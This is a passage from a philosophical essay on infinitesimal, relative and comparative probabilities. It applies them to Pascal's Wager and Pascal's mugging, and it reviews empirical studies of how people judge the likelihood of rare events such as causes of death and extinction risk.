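- The even numbers have the shares 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, …, which equal 1/2 at even positions and fall slightly short at odd ones. Their probability is either 1/2 or (1 − ε)/2, depending on the ultrafilter.

Non-Archimedean probability requires a different rule for adding infinitely many probabilities. If we add the tickets one at a time, the running totals ε, 2ε, 3ε, … all remain infinitesimal. They also have no limit, because if a number s is greater than all of them, so is s − ε. The ordinary infinite sum therefore does not exist. Non-Archimedean probability instead adds the probabilities of the tickets within each finite set first and then passes to the infinite case, which gives a total of 1.

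Suppose Ann and Ben each draw a number from a separate fair lottery of this kind. If Ann sees that hers is 1,000,000, only a million of Ben's possible numbers are as low as that, so under the new rule his is higher with probability 1 − 1,000,000ε. Whatever number she saw, she would be nearly certain that Ben's was higher, and Ben would likewise be nearly certain that Ann's was higher. They cannot both be nearly certain of this before they look, yet each knows that they will be after looking.

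Philosophers call this a failure of conglomerability, the principle that if an event's probability lies between two bounds conditional on each possible answer to some question, its unconditional probability lies between them too. Alexander Pruss has used such failures to argue against infinitesimals. Nicholas DiBella replied in 2018 that they arise for any non-Archimedean ranking of events, even one without numbers, so the problem is not specific to infinitesimal probabilities. That does not make Ann's predicament any less strange. Real-valued probabilities without countable additivity have the same problem.

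### What a relative probability of 0 discards

In Sklar's three-outcome example, let ε be an infinitesimal instead of a real number that shrinks to 0. Outcome a has probability 1 − ε, and "a or b" has the greater probability 1 − ε + 2ε/3 = 1 − ε/3. Under the relative probability function, these events were equally likely because 1 + 0 = 1. With infinitesimals, 1 + ε is greater than 1, so adding a possible outcome to an event always raises its probability. An agent can see that a ticket on "a or b" is better than a ticket on a by comparing the whole events, without setting aside the outcome they share.

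Updating also works better with infinitesimals. Suppose a hypothesis is ε times as likely as its rival, and the agent then receives evidence that is 1/ε times as likely on the hypothesis as on the rival. The posterior ratio is ε × 1/ε = 1, whereas Sklar's rule gives 0 · ∞ = *, and the ratio stays at * whatever evidence follows. Brian Skyrms suggested in 1983 that an agent could use infinitesimals as a kind of long-term memory, in which each new piece of evidence moves old information to a smaller order of infinitesimal instead of destroying it.

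Finite evidence still cannot raise an infinitesimal to an ordinary probability. If Pascal gave the mugger's promise an infinitesimal credence ε, and then saw an alley full of gold that made the promise a trillion times as likely, his new credence would be about 10^12 × ε, which is also infinitesimal.

### Similar events with different probabilities

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals cannot save regularity. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, sets out the argument in detail. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second for ever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and then all the later tosses must too. But the later tosses are also an endless run of fair tosses, starting a second later, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Hence x = x/2. Infinitesimals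 obey the same algebra as real numbers, so x = 0 is the only solution even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed.

A defender of infinitesimals has to deny that the two runs have the same probability. In the usual mathematical model, "every toss lands heads" contains one infinite sequence, whereas "every toss after the first lands heads" contains two, because the first toss could go either way. If the larger event is twice as likely, as is natural, x = x/2 never arises. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, agrees that the events are not isomorphic (they differ in structure). He recasts the argument in terms of shifting a sequence of tosses by one place and concludes that it still fails. Ruth Weintraub objected in 2008 that Williamson's assumption that relabelling the tosses cannot change a probability already rules out infinitesimal probabilities.

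Parker replies that this confuses physical events with the sets that represent them. Different sets represent the two runs, but the runs themselves differ only in when they start. If the laws of physics are the same at all times, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on local circumstances, the two runs must have the same chance. A defender of regularity has to give up one of these assumptions. In *Weintraub's Response to Williamson's Coin Flip Argument* (2021), Parker finds a similar assumption in Williamson's remarks, that intrinsic, qualitative circumstances determine chances.

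A related argument involves only one throw of a dart. Suppose we mark a point on a circle, then another one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and continue for ever. No two marks coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. If we rotate the whole set by one radian, we get the same set without its first point. If rotation never changes a probability, the dart is exactly as likely to hit the set with that point as without it, so the point has probability 0. Parker assumes only that a perfectly symmetric throw is possible, not that real throws are perfectly symmetric. Someone who insists on regularity must say that such a throw is impossible, and could add that the true laws differ from symmetric ones by infinitesimal amounts that no experiment would detect.

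Non-Archimedean probability loses these symmetries, and Wenmackers lists this among its drawbacks. The symmetries can still hold to within an infinitesimal, which would be enough for any practical calculation with finite stakes. But this defence is awkward for someone who introduced infinitesimals because such small differences in probability were supposed to matter.

### Which infinitesimal?

Adam Elga raised another objection in 2004, while considering how to compare theories of physical law that all give the actual history of the world a probability of 0. Replacing the zeros with infinitesimals would allow the theories to be ranked by the probability they give that history, but the ranking would depend on the choice of infinitesimals rather than the merits of the theories. Elga showed that any infinitesimal could replace a given zero, and the theories give no reason to prefer one to another.

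The objection also applies to small examples. In Sklar's example, replacing ε with 1,000ε or ε² throughout leaves b twice as likely as c, and both infinitely less likely than a. An agent whose beliefs consist of those comparisons has no reason to pick one of these numbers over the others.

Frederik Herzberg replied to Elga that mathematicians do not treat all infinitesimal probability functions as equally good. They construct a particular one for a purpose, such as modelling the random motion of a particle, and judge it by whether it leads to further results. Wenmackers points out that real-valued probabilities on infinite spaces also involve arbitrary choices, such as which sets have a probability. Both replies reasonably defend infinitesimals as a mathematical tool, but they help less if the infinitesimal is supposed to be someone's actual degree of belief, because we cannot infer which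 infinitesimal the person has from what is useful to mathematicians.

Pruss proved in 2013 that no single number system, even a hyperreal one, can secure regularity for every outcome space, because some space is always too large for it. Hájek describes this as an arms race, in which for each richer set of probabilities there is a spinner with still more places to stop. Non-Archimedean probability avoids this problem by constructing a number system for each space, but it gives up a single scale for all probabilities.

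Easwaran argues that the hyperreals have more structure than credences physically have, so they cannot faithfully model what defenders of regularity want to represent. In a fair lottery, for example, whether someone's credence in an even number is 1/2 or (1 − ε)/2 depends on an ultrafilter that nobody can specify, and it is hard to see what in a person's head could select it. This objection applies less to Hammond's field, because it needs no ultrafilter.

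In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) try to show what an infinitesimal credence might look like in practice. Rene is offered a free ticket in a fair infinite lottery with a $10 prize. She would rather have the ticket than not, but she would not pay any amount for it. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the ticket is worth more than nothing but less than every positive sum, so her credence that it will win must be infinitesimal.

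Rene's preferences make sense, but an agent who had a credence of 0 and broke ties as Easwaran suggests could share them. An infinite prize could reveal the size of Rene's credence in money terms, but no finite prize would, because an infinitesimal chance of any finite prize is worth less than a cent.

### Infinitesimal credences and Pascal's Wager

The usual formulation of Pascal's Wager represents its infinite reward by ∞, which stays the same when halved or increased by 1. This makes the argument insensitive to how probable God is, as Pascal wanted, but it also makes the argument invalid. Hájek and Jackson describe someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Her expected utility is 1/2 × ∞ = ∞, the same as if she wagered outright. It would also be the same if she wagered only if she won a lottery with a million tickets. Hájek suspects that anything a person does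 has some probability of ending in a wager for God, in which case every option has infinite expected utility and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

Hyperreal numbers do not swallow one another, so the result depends on which numbers we multiply:

| Credence in God | Utility of salvation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| ε | α | 1 |
| 5ε | α | 5 |
| ε² | α | ε (infinitesimal) |
| ε | α² | α (infinite) |

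Suppose a religious life is worth 8 and a secular life 10 if there is no God, and salvation is worth an infinite amount α. Someone whose credence in God is the infinitesimal ε = 1/α values the wager at εα + 8(1 − ε), or very nearly 9. She should decline, because the secular life is worth very nearly 10. With a credence of 5ε, the wager is worth about 13, and she should accept. Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, concludes that a small enough infinitesimal can neutralize an infinite utility, and that the Wager then depends on the exact numbers, just as it does when salvation has a large finite value.

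In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy (2018) thinks that the product of an infinitesimal probability and an infinite payoff should be undefined if we keep ∞ as Pascal understood it. If ∞ is so large that adding to it makes no difference, there should be a matching infinitesimal so small that taking away part of it makes no difference. We could divide an infinite collection into infinitely many equal groups of one, two, three or any other number of members, so there is no reason to pick a particular number as the product of the two. Multiplying them is like multiplying 0 by ∞ in Sklar's theory. The expected utility of the wager is then undefined, so the rule of maximizing expected utility does not require anyone to take it. Oppy also rejects using hyperreal or similar numbers instead, because the verdict would depend on values that nobody has any reason to choose.

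The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention the argument that credence in God should be infinitesimal because there are infinitely many possible gods to consider. Richard Gale imagined a god who rewards only believers who step on exactly one crack in the pavement during their lives, another who requires two cracks, and so on. Oppy replies that this list does not require infinitesimals, because we could give the gods probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Only an uncountable collection of gods would prevent us from giving each one a positive real probability.

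An infinitesimal credence would not protect Pascal from a mugger who offered infinite rewards. Bostrom's mugger offers only finite ones, but suppose another promises α² extra days of happy life, where α is infinite. At a credence of ε = 1/α, the promise is worth εα² = α days, far more than a wallet worth one day. If Pascal lowers his credence to ε², the mugger can promise α³ days, which is again worth α days. As in the finite case, the mugger can increase the promise by a larger factor than Pascal reduces his credence.

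### Surreal decision theory

Chen and Rubio use John Conway's surreal numbers, which include all the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones, to develop a decision theory for infinite utilities. Conway builds each number from two sets of earlier numbers, a left set whose members are all smaller than the new number and a right set whose members are all larger. If the left set is {0, 1, 2, 3, …} and the right set is empty, the new number is ω, which is infinite. If the left set is {0} and the right set is {1, 1/2, 1/4, …}, it is the infinitesimal 1/ω. The usual rules of arithmetic apply, so ω − 1 is less than ω, and ω/2 is half of ω.

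In "Surreal Decisions", Chen and Rubio prove that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected surreal utility if her preferences satisfy close relatives of the standard axioms. The standard continuity axiom requires that if y ranks between x and z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. Infinite utilities violate this axiom when probabilities must be real, because any positive chance of salvation is better than a dollar, and a zero chance is worse. The important change is to allow surreal probabilities in these gambles. If salvation has infinite utility ω and a dollar has utility 1, then a 1/ω chance of salvation, and otherwise nothing, is exactly as good as the dollar.

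Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is now worth about ω/2, so wagering outright is better. But other gods cause more trouble. In one of their examples, Zeus rewards only his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else:

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
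| Worship Athena | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Worship no god | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

For someone with credences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in the four columns, worshipping Zeus has an expected utility of 0.7ω + 10 and atheism has −0.1ω + 10. With credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, Zeus has 0.1ω + 50 and atheism has 0.3ω + 50. Chen and Rubio conclude that the Wager is coherent, but that people still have to consider the evidence about which gods exist.

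The sizes of the infinities also matter. If Apollo's reward is infinitely greater than Zeus's, atheism is the better choice even when the agent's credence in Apollo is only 0.1. It is again the worse choice if that credence is the reciprocal of Apollo's reward, because the chance of the reward is then worth only one unit. This is similar to the problem of the mugger, and the theory's answer depends on the agent's credences.

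Chen and Rubio also describe a preference that their surreal theory can represent and finite utilities cannot. Theresa has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, each of whom offers a reward of ω, and no amount of money would persuade her to switch to Ra. The difference between the wagers is 0.2ω, which exceeds any finite sum. If salvation had a finite value, a large enough bribe would persuade her. A large enough bribe would also persuade her in the surreal theory if her credences differed by only 1/ω, which Chen and Rubio accept as a limitation. They also restrict the theory to finite sets of possibilities. Pascal believed that salvation was the best thing possible, and Hájek objects that in this theory it no longer is, because ω + 1 is greater than ω. Chen and Rubio reply that they care less about being faithful to Pascal than about solving the decision problem.

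### Relative utilities

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, does for utility much what Sklar does for probability. He replaces the utility of an outcome with a comparison, U(A, B; Z), which gives the value of A relative to B when we measure both from a base point Z that is no better than either. For ordinary utilities it is a ratio of differences:

U(A, B; Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)].

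If Z is worth 0, A is worth 6 and B is worth 2, the utility of A relative to B is 3. Bartha also allows relative utilities of 0 and ∞, which he defines by preferences instead of infinite numbers. Suppose A is at least as good as B. Then A is infinitely better than B if every gamble that gives a positive real chance of A, and Z otherwise, is at least as good as getting B for certain. Bartha must therefore drop the continuity axiom, but he keeps the other standard axioms.

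In Bartha's account, an agent decides by measuring every outcome relative to the best one available. In Pascal's Wager, salvation has the value 1 relative to itself and every earthly outcome has the value 0. If God's existence has probability q, wagering has an expected relative utility of q, tossing a coin to decide has q/2, and refusing has 0. Wagering is therefore best however small q is, as long as it is a positive real number. Hájek had asked for a way to represent salvation so that adding to it would not make it better, but a half chance of it would be worse than certainty. He thought this impossible. Bartha answers that relative utilities can meet both requirements, though a single utility number cannot.

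The method loses information just as a relative probability of 0 does. If two actions give the same chance of salvation and one also brings earthly happiness, they tie when we measure them against salvation. Bartha therefore treats a maximal score as necessary for the best action but not always sufficient. The agent can recover the difference by measuring the earthly outcomes against one another.

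When two gods offer equal rewards, Bartha's rule favours the more probable one. He also considers two gods who offer endless life, Argle with finite happiness at each moment and Bargle with infinite happiness at each moment. If Bargle's reward is infinitely better than Argle's, the agent should wager for Bargle however improbable he is. Bartha prefers his Parallax Postulate, which gives two rewards a relative utility of 1 if both are infinitely good from an earthly base point. The agent should then choose by probability alone, and so would not give up a good chance of Argle's heaven for a tiny chance of Bargle's. Bartha presents this as prudent advice that others may reject, not as a requirement of rationality.

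Oppy objects that Bartha removes infinite utilities from the calculation but assumes that all credences are real numbers. Oppy sees no good reason to exclude infinitesimal credences if infinite utilities are legitimate. If the credence were an infinitesimal so small that halving it made no difference, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager would again be as good as wagering outright. Hyperreal credences would avoid that tie, since ε/2 is less than ε, but they would bring back the question of which infinitesimal to use.

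When no outcome is infinitely better than another, Bartha's rule ranks options the same way as ordinary expected utility. All the payoffs in Bostrom's mugging are finite, so measuring them relative to the mugger's promise only rescales them, and handing over the wallet still ranks highest.

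## Orderings of likelihood without numbers

Easwaran objected that the hyperreals have more structure than anyone's credences do. A comparative ordering has much less structure. The agent judges only whether one event is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely, without giving numbers or ratios. These judgements are often the easiest to make. For example, a traveller may be sure that her flight is more likely to be late than cancelled without any idea of either probability.

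An observer can discover such an ordering from choices alone. *Subjective inference* (Mackenzie, 2025) describes the classic method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Every event has a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. If someone would rather have a free ticket on A than one on B, she considers A more likely.

### De Finetti's axioms

In 1931 Bruno de Finetti asked what an ordering must be like to come from a probability distribution. The axioms that grew out of his work are, in Mackenzie's version:

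- Completeness: for any two events, at least one is as likely as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
- Monotonicity: an event is at least as likely as any event it contains.
- Separability: if C overlaps neither A nor B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

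Separability is de Finetti's axiom. If rain, snow and hail are mutually exclusive and rain is more likely than snow, then "rain or hail" must be more likely than "snow or hail". Any ordering that comes from real-valued credences has this property, because adding the same probability to two others never changes which is larger.

Sklar's comparisons of events violate additivity, because {b} is more likely than the empty event but {a, b} is only as likely as {a}. The comparisons of the detective who cannot compare the staff with the strangers violate completeness. Infinitesimal probabilities and lexicographic lists satisfy all four axioms.

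### Five outcomes that no probabilities fit

De Finetti wanted to know whether the axioms are enough, so that every ordering that satisfies them comes from some probability distribution. With four outcomes or fewer they are. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes in 1959, which Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, also discuss. With the outcomes numbered from 1 to 5, it includes these comparisons:

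| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} |

Suppose that probabilities p1 to p5 fit all four rows. Then the probabilities of the events on the left must add up to less than those of the events on the right. The totals are

left: p4 + (p2 + p3) + (p1 + p5) + (p1 + p3 + p4) = 2p1 + p2 + 2p3 + 2p4 + p5

right: (p1 + p3) + (p1 + p4) + (p3 + p4) + (p2 + p5) = 2p1 + p2 + 2p3 + 2p4 + p5.

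They are equal, so no probabilities fit.

An ordering with these four comparisons can satisfy de Finetti's axioms. Conder and Slinko prove a general method for building such orderings, but this case needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose we give outcomes 1 to 5 the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and rank events by total weight. The two events in each row of the table then tie, with weights of 6, 7, 11 and 12. The five other ties all come from adding the same outcomes to both sides of a row. For example, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3} both weigh 8. We then break the four ties as the table requires, and each of the others in the same direction as the row it comes from. Separability holds because we treated related ties alike. Transitivity holds because at most two events have any given weight, so breaking the ties cannot create a cycle.

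Dividing the weights by 24 gives a probability distribution that never reverses the agent's comparisons, although it assigns equal probability to some events that she ranks one above the other. Conder and Slinko call such orderings almost representable. Infinitesimals or a second distribution further down a lexicographic list cannot break these ties to match her ordering, because the argument from the totals requires only that adding larger quantities gives a larger sum, which is also true in those systems.

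A practical objection to such beliefs is that they can lose an agent money. Suppose she holds $1 tickets on the four events on the left, and would pay a cent to exchange any of them for a ticket on the event to its right. After four exchanges she is four cents poorer, and her new tickets pay exactly what the old ones would have paid: $2 in total if outcome 1, 3 or 4 happens and $1 if outcome 2 or 5 happens. It would be sensible for her to consider all four exchanges together before accepting any, but that means checking more than de Finetti's axioms require.

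### Scott's condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, and Dana Scott restated it in 1964 in the form most later authors used. Scott's condition applies to two lists of events of the same length, where each outcome belongs to as many events in one list as in the other. It forbids the agent to rank every event in one list at least as high as its counterpart in the other, and at least one of them higher. The two columns of the table violate this condition.

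On a finite space, an ordering comes from a probability distribution if and only if it satisfies de Finetti's axioms and Scott's condition. We can write each strict comparison as a row of numbers, with 1 for an outcome that is only in the more likely event, −1 for one that is only in the less likely event, and 0 for the rest. If {1, 3} is more likely than {4}, for example, the row is (1, 0, 1, −1, 0). Probabilities fit a comparison if multiplying each one by the number in its place and adding the results gives a positive total. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, some probabilities fit every row unless a combination of the rows, each used a whole number of times, adds up to zero in every place. Scott's condition rules out exactly those combinations.

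It can take many comparisons to reveal a contradiction in an ordering. If the ordering satisfies de Finetti's axioms, two or three are never enough, but with five outcomes, four always reveal a contradiction if there is one. The mathematician Peter Fishburn conjectured that n outcomes never require more than n − 1 comparisons. Conder and Slinko disproved this with an ordering of seven outcomes in which every contradiction involves at least seven different comparisons.

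Scott's condition is therefore hard to regard as a basic principle of reasoning. De Finetti's axioms are plausible to someone who has never heard of numerical probabilities, but the main reason to accept Scott's condition is that it guarantees that probabilities matching the ordering exist. Conder and Slinko say that conditions of this kind look "rather unnatural and complicated".

### Savage's richer assumptions

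In 1954, Savage instead kept the axioms simple but assumed that the agent compares many more events, enough for her comparisons alone to determine a numerical probability. Suppose she also considers a wheel that can stop in any of 100 equal sectors. If she thinks rain is exactly as likely as the wheel stopping in one of the first 60, her probability of rain is 0.6. If she thinks rain is more likely than 60 sectors but less likely than 61, her probability is between 0.60 and 0.61, and a wheel with more sectors narrows the range.

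Formally, Savage assumes that whenever B is more likely than A, the agent can divide all the possibilities into finitely many parts, each so small that adding it to A still leaves A less likely than B. Every strict comparison then has a gap of some positive real size. This rules out the five-outcome ordering, whose slight preferences have no such gaps. Mackenzie describes an alternative from Villegas, which adds two other conditions to de Finetti's axioms. The first is that every possible event can be divided into two possible parts. The second is a form of continuity: if no event in a growing sequence is more likely than B, the limit of the sequence isn't either. Together with de Finetti's axioms, these conditions guarantee that exactly one probability distribution fits the ordering.

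These assumptions exclude events that are possible but infinitely unlikely. Suppose b is such an event, less likely than one sector of a wheel with any finite number of equal sectors. Since b is more likely than the empty event, Savage's assumption requires that all the possibilities can be divided into some finite number n of parts, each less likely than b. But at least one of those parts must be at least as likely as one sector of a wheel with n equal sectors, which is more likely than b. Anyone who accepts the assumption must therefore rank the dart's landing on a given point as equal in likelihood to an impossible event. Villegas's continuity assumption similarly excludes the lexicographic ordering in which an infinite series of outcomes becomes more likely than w only when all of them are combined.

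### Where "twice as likely" comes from

Some philosophers think that comparisons are all there is to degrees of belief, and that numbers are only a convenient way to describe them. H. Orri Stefánsson has defended this view, called comparativism, and Edward Elliott has criticized it. Much of the dispute concerns ratios. People seem to mean something when they say that one event is twice as likely as another, but an ordering contains no ratios.

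Comparativists can define "twice as likely" by analogy with length. One rod is twice as long as another if it matches two copies of the shorter rod laid end to end, and we can check this without a ruler. Similarly, A is twice as likely as B if it is exactly as likely as "C or D", where C and D cannot both happen and each is exactly as likely as B. The definition uses only judgements of equal likelihood.

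This approach works only if the agent has opinions about suitable events C and D. Suppose she has considered only rain, snow and hail. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 order all the combinations of these events in the same way as probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, but rain is twice as likely as snow on the first assignment and ten times as likely on the second. A comparativist can reply that real people also have opinions about coins and dice, which can serve as C and D, or he can accept that there is no fact about the ratio where such opinions are missing. The second reply is consistent, but it implies that a forecaster who firmly feels that rain is twice as likely as snow, and has no opinions about coins, dice or anything similar, is mistaken about her own beliefs.

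Another difficulty is that many numerical scales fit the same ordering. If we square every probability, the order of events stays the same, but an event that was twice as likely as another gets four times its number. Comparativists can reply that length raises the same issue, and that we choose the scale on which the values of separate things add when we combine them because it is the simplest. Critics can answer that a person's choices between bets seem to favour one scale, whether or not it is convenient. Someone who values each extra dollar equally and thinks rain twice as likely as snow would exchange a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for one that pays a little over $2 if it snows, but not for one that pays a little under $2. Calculating with the squared probabilities would wrongly put the threshold at $4.

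Elliott has argued that people whose beliefs break the axioms are also a problem for comparativists. Many people sometimes rank a detailed story as more likely than a simpler event that is part of it, which violates monotonicity. No probability distribution fits their ordering, so the comparativist's method gives them no degrees of belief, even though they may clearly be far more confident of the sunrise than of a flood. The method also gives no degrees of belief to the agent with the five-outcome ordering, although she satisfies all of de Finetti's axioms.

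Sklar takes ratios as basic, so he doesn't need to search for copies. But his agent has to judge how many times as likely one event is as another, which is a more demanding judgment than an ordering requires.

Mackenzie's theorem shows that even a detailed ordering can leave the strength of a belief undetermined. He considers someone who ranks events by how much a private clue has raised or lowered their probabilities. In one example, she gives an archer's arrow a 77% chance of hitting the bullseye and then learns that it missed. An observer who sees only her ranking, and assumes she learned something about where the arrow landed, can work out all her new beliefs, but not her old ones, because an initial chance of about 51% could produce the same ranking.

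### Why an ordering cannot settle Pascal's mugging

Bostrom's Pascal has a wallet worth one happy day and a promise of 10^18 more. Consider two credences he might have that the mugger will keep the promise:

| Credence | Expected gain from handing over the wallet | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | (10^−16 × 10^18) − 1 = 99 days | Pay |
| 10^−19 | (10^−19 × 10^18) − 1 = −0.9 days | Refuse |

The ordering is the same in both rows. Keeping the promise is more likely than the impossible event and less likely than breaking the promise, and one or the other is certain. An agent who has only this ordering cannot tell which row describes him. He could use it to decide which of two muggers to trust if both promised the same reward for the same price, but he could not use it to weigh a difference in probability against a difference in payoff.

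An ordering also reflects evidence poorly. To update it, the agent compares only the parts of events that are consistent with what she has learned. Pascal's odds take 54 doublings to pass even, and only the last changes the ordering, by moving "honest" above "dishonest". The decision whether to pay might have changed long before that.

Pascal could decide without naming a probability if he added some reference events to his ordering, as Savage's approach suggests. The promise is worth the wallet if its probability is above 10^−18. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 59 times in a row is about 1.7 × 10^−18, and the chance of 60 heads is about 8.7 × 10^−19. If he thinks the promise is at least as likely as 59 heads, he should pay, and if he thinks it is no more likely than 60 heads, he should refuse.

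But the mugger can still raise the promise, and each thousandfold increase adds about ten tosses to the run of heads that marks the threshold. To keep refusing, Pascal must judge each larger promise less likely to be kept than a longer run of heads, or judge the promise less likely than every finite run, which would make it infinitely unlikely, contrary to Savage's assumption. He can use his ordering to decide about the wallet only if it includes reference events, and with enough of them he would decide as he would with a real-valued credence. He could also leave some comparisons open, but then he needs a rule for choosing without them.

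### Whether people judge rare events better by comparison

People might be better at comparing likelihoods than at putting numbers on them, even if both lead to the same decisions in theory. Lichtenstein and her colleagues mention a 1972 study by Judith Selvidge in which five people ranked accidents and crimes by frequency fairly well but estimated the frequencies badly.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested this on a larger scale. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death. The participants judged which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen person in the United States in the next year, and how many times as likely it was. The true ratios ran from 1.25 to about 100,000. Five pairs included smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949. The researchers left those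 pairs out of their analysis of ratios because calculating the true ratio would have meant dividing by zero, but 97% of the students still ranked heart disease above smallpox.

In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause directly. The researchers gave them one figure as a guide, either 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents or 1,000 from electrocution.

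Participants in the first experiment could generally identify the more common cause of death when it was at least twice as common. They were much worse at estimating how many times as common it was. The median student's ratios were wrong by an average factor of 22.5, and the median League member's by 17.6. Asthma killed over 900 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average estimate was 1.5 times.

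When Lichtenstein and colleagues calculated ratios from the direct estimates, neither method was consistently closer to the truth. Comparison did better when the true ratio was 10 or more, and worse when it was lower. Two pairs from their data illustrate this:

| Pair | True ratio | Students' direct comparison | Ratios calculated from the two groups' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke to botulism | 102,000 | 106 | 28 and 54 |
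| Motor vehicle accidents to diabetes | 1.42 | 356 | 23 and 33 |

Comparing a rare event with a common one involves a large ratio, so the result slightly favours comparison for the events that matter here, but a ratio of 106 is still too small by a factor of nearly 1,000. Vitamin poisoning, the rarest cause that killed anyone, killed about one person in 200 million a year. That is far more likely than anything Pascal was asked to consider, and we cannot tell from these experiments how well people would do at 10^−16.

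The ratios were much more consistent than they were accurate. On average, the students judged all accidents combined to be 26.3 times as likely a cause of death as stroke, and stroke 10.5 times as likely as emphysema. Sklar's composition axiom then requires accidents to be about 276 times as likely as emphysema, and their average answer was 269. Yet stroke killed nearly twice as many people as accidents did. Individuals were also consistent, at least in their rankings. Each participant compared 18 sets of three causes in which they could have contradicted themselves by ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. The median participant did so in only one set.

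Later research has cast doubt on the study's more famous conclusion, that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with similar data from Germany and Switzerland. The pattern appeared in the original data but not in the other two sets, and the combined evidence counted against it. All three sets consisted of direct estimates, so Pachur's results do not show whether comparison helps.

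Selvidge had also proposed a scale on which people place an unfamiliar event among familiar ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar for the risk of human extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes a survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, or 750,000 and 600,000 times smaller.

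Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, so the survey cannot show which answers were better. It also changed the form of the answer when it added the reference events, and either change could have caused the drop. A follow-up left out the least likely of the reference events, and several people chose the lowest number offered. Karger says that they may have been badly calibrated or may only have meant that the risk is very low. If they meant the latter, their answers were comparisons that placed extinction below everything on the list, and the number came from the bottom of the list rather than from their own estimate.

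Reference events can help in particular cases. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely someone in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. He added that the institute did not yet know whether the method works on average, and had not tried it on experts or on forecasters with strong records.

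Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute after its tournament on existential risks, had proposed asking forecasters whether an event is more or less likely than an anchor such as a lightning strike. The plan was to check whether their judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and to measure their accuracy in simulated worlds where the right answers are known. Karger later told 80,000 Hours that, in early data from a few hundred people, some ways of asking about unlikely events produced more accurate forecasts than others, but he was not sure the result would hold up.

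Morris also explains why such tests matter for policy. If forecasters cannot tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would treat the smaller probability as the larger one. Pascal has the same difficulty in a more extreme form. The credences that led him to opposite decisions differ by a factor of 1,000, while the survey's change of method shifted the public's median estimates by a factor several hundred times larger.

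## Choosing with finite, zero and undefined comparisons

An ordering alone does not settle Pascal's decision, because the decision depends on a ratio. A relative probability function may give him that ratio, but it may also give him 0 or *, and then multiplying and adding are not always enough to decide. Sklar does not propose a decision theory, so the rules for these cases have to come from economists and philosophers working on related problems.

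### A finite ratio

Let r be the probability that the mugger is honest relative to the probability that he is dishonest. The wallet is worth 1 and the promised reward is worth V. If Pascal pays an honest mugger, he gains V − 1, and if he pays a dishonest one, he loses 1. If he refuses, nothing changes. Writing p for the ordinary probability of honesty, paying is better when

p(V − 1) − (1 − p) > 0.

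Since r = p/(1 − p), dividing both terms by 1 − p gives

r(V − 1) > 1.

For Bostrom's Pascal, r is about 10^−16 and V is 10^18, so the left side is about 100 and he should pay. He would be indifferent if the promise were 10^16 days, the same as with ordinary credences.

To compare two options with any number of outcomes, Pascal picks a reference outcome s, multiplies each P(x, s) by how much the first option beats the second in outcome x, and adds up the results. The first option is better if the sum is positive. Converting the ratios to ordinary probabilities would divide the sum by a positive constant, which cannot change its sign. So as long as every ratio is positive and finite, a relative probability function leads to the same choices as real-valued credences.

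Ratios are still somewhat convenient to work with, because outcomes in which both options pay the same can be ignored. Suppose a traveller can have one of two free insurance policies. One pays $3,000 if she loses her luggage, and the other pays $5,000 if she breaks a leg. She should take the first if she is more than 5/3 times as likely to lose her luggage as to break a leg, and she doesn't need to know how likely an uneventful trip is. If each policy costs $20, she does need an opinion about that to decide whether to buy either, because she would pay the premium even if the trip were uneventful.

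We can compare the free policies even if both accidents are infinitely less likely than an uneventful trip. If we gave both accidents an ordinary probability of 0, the policies would tie.

### A ratio of zero

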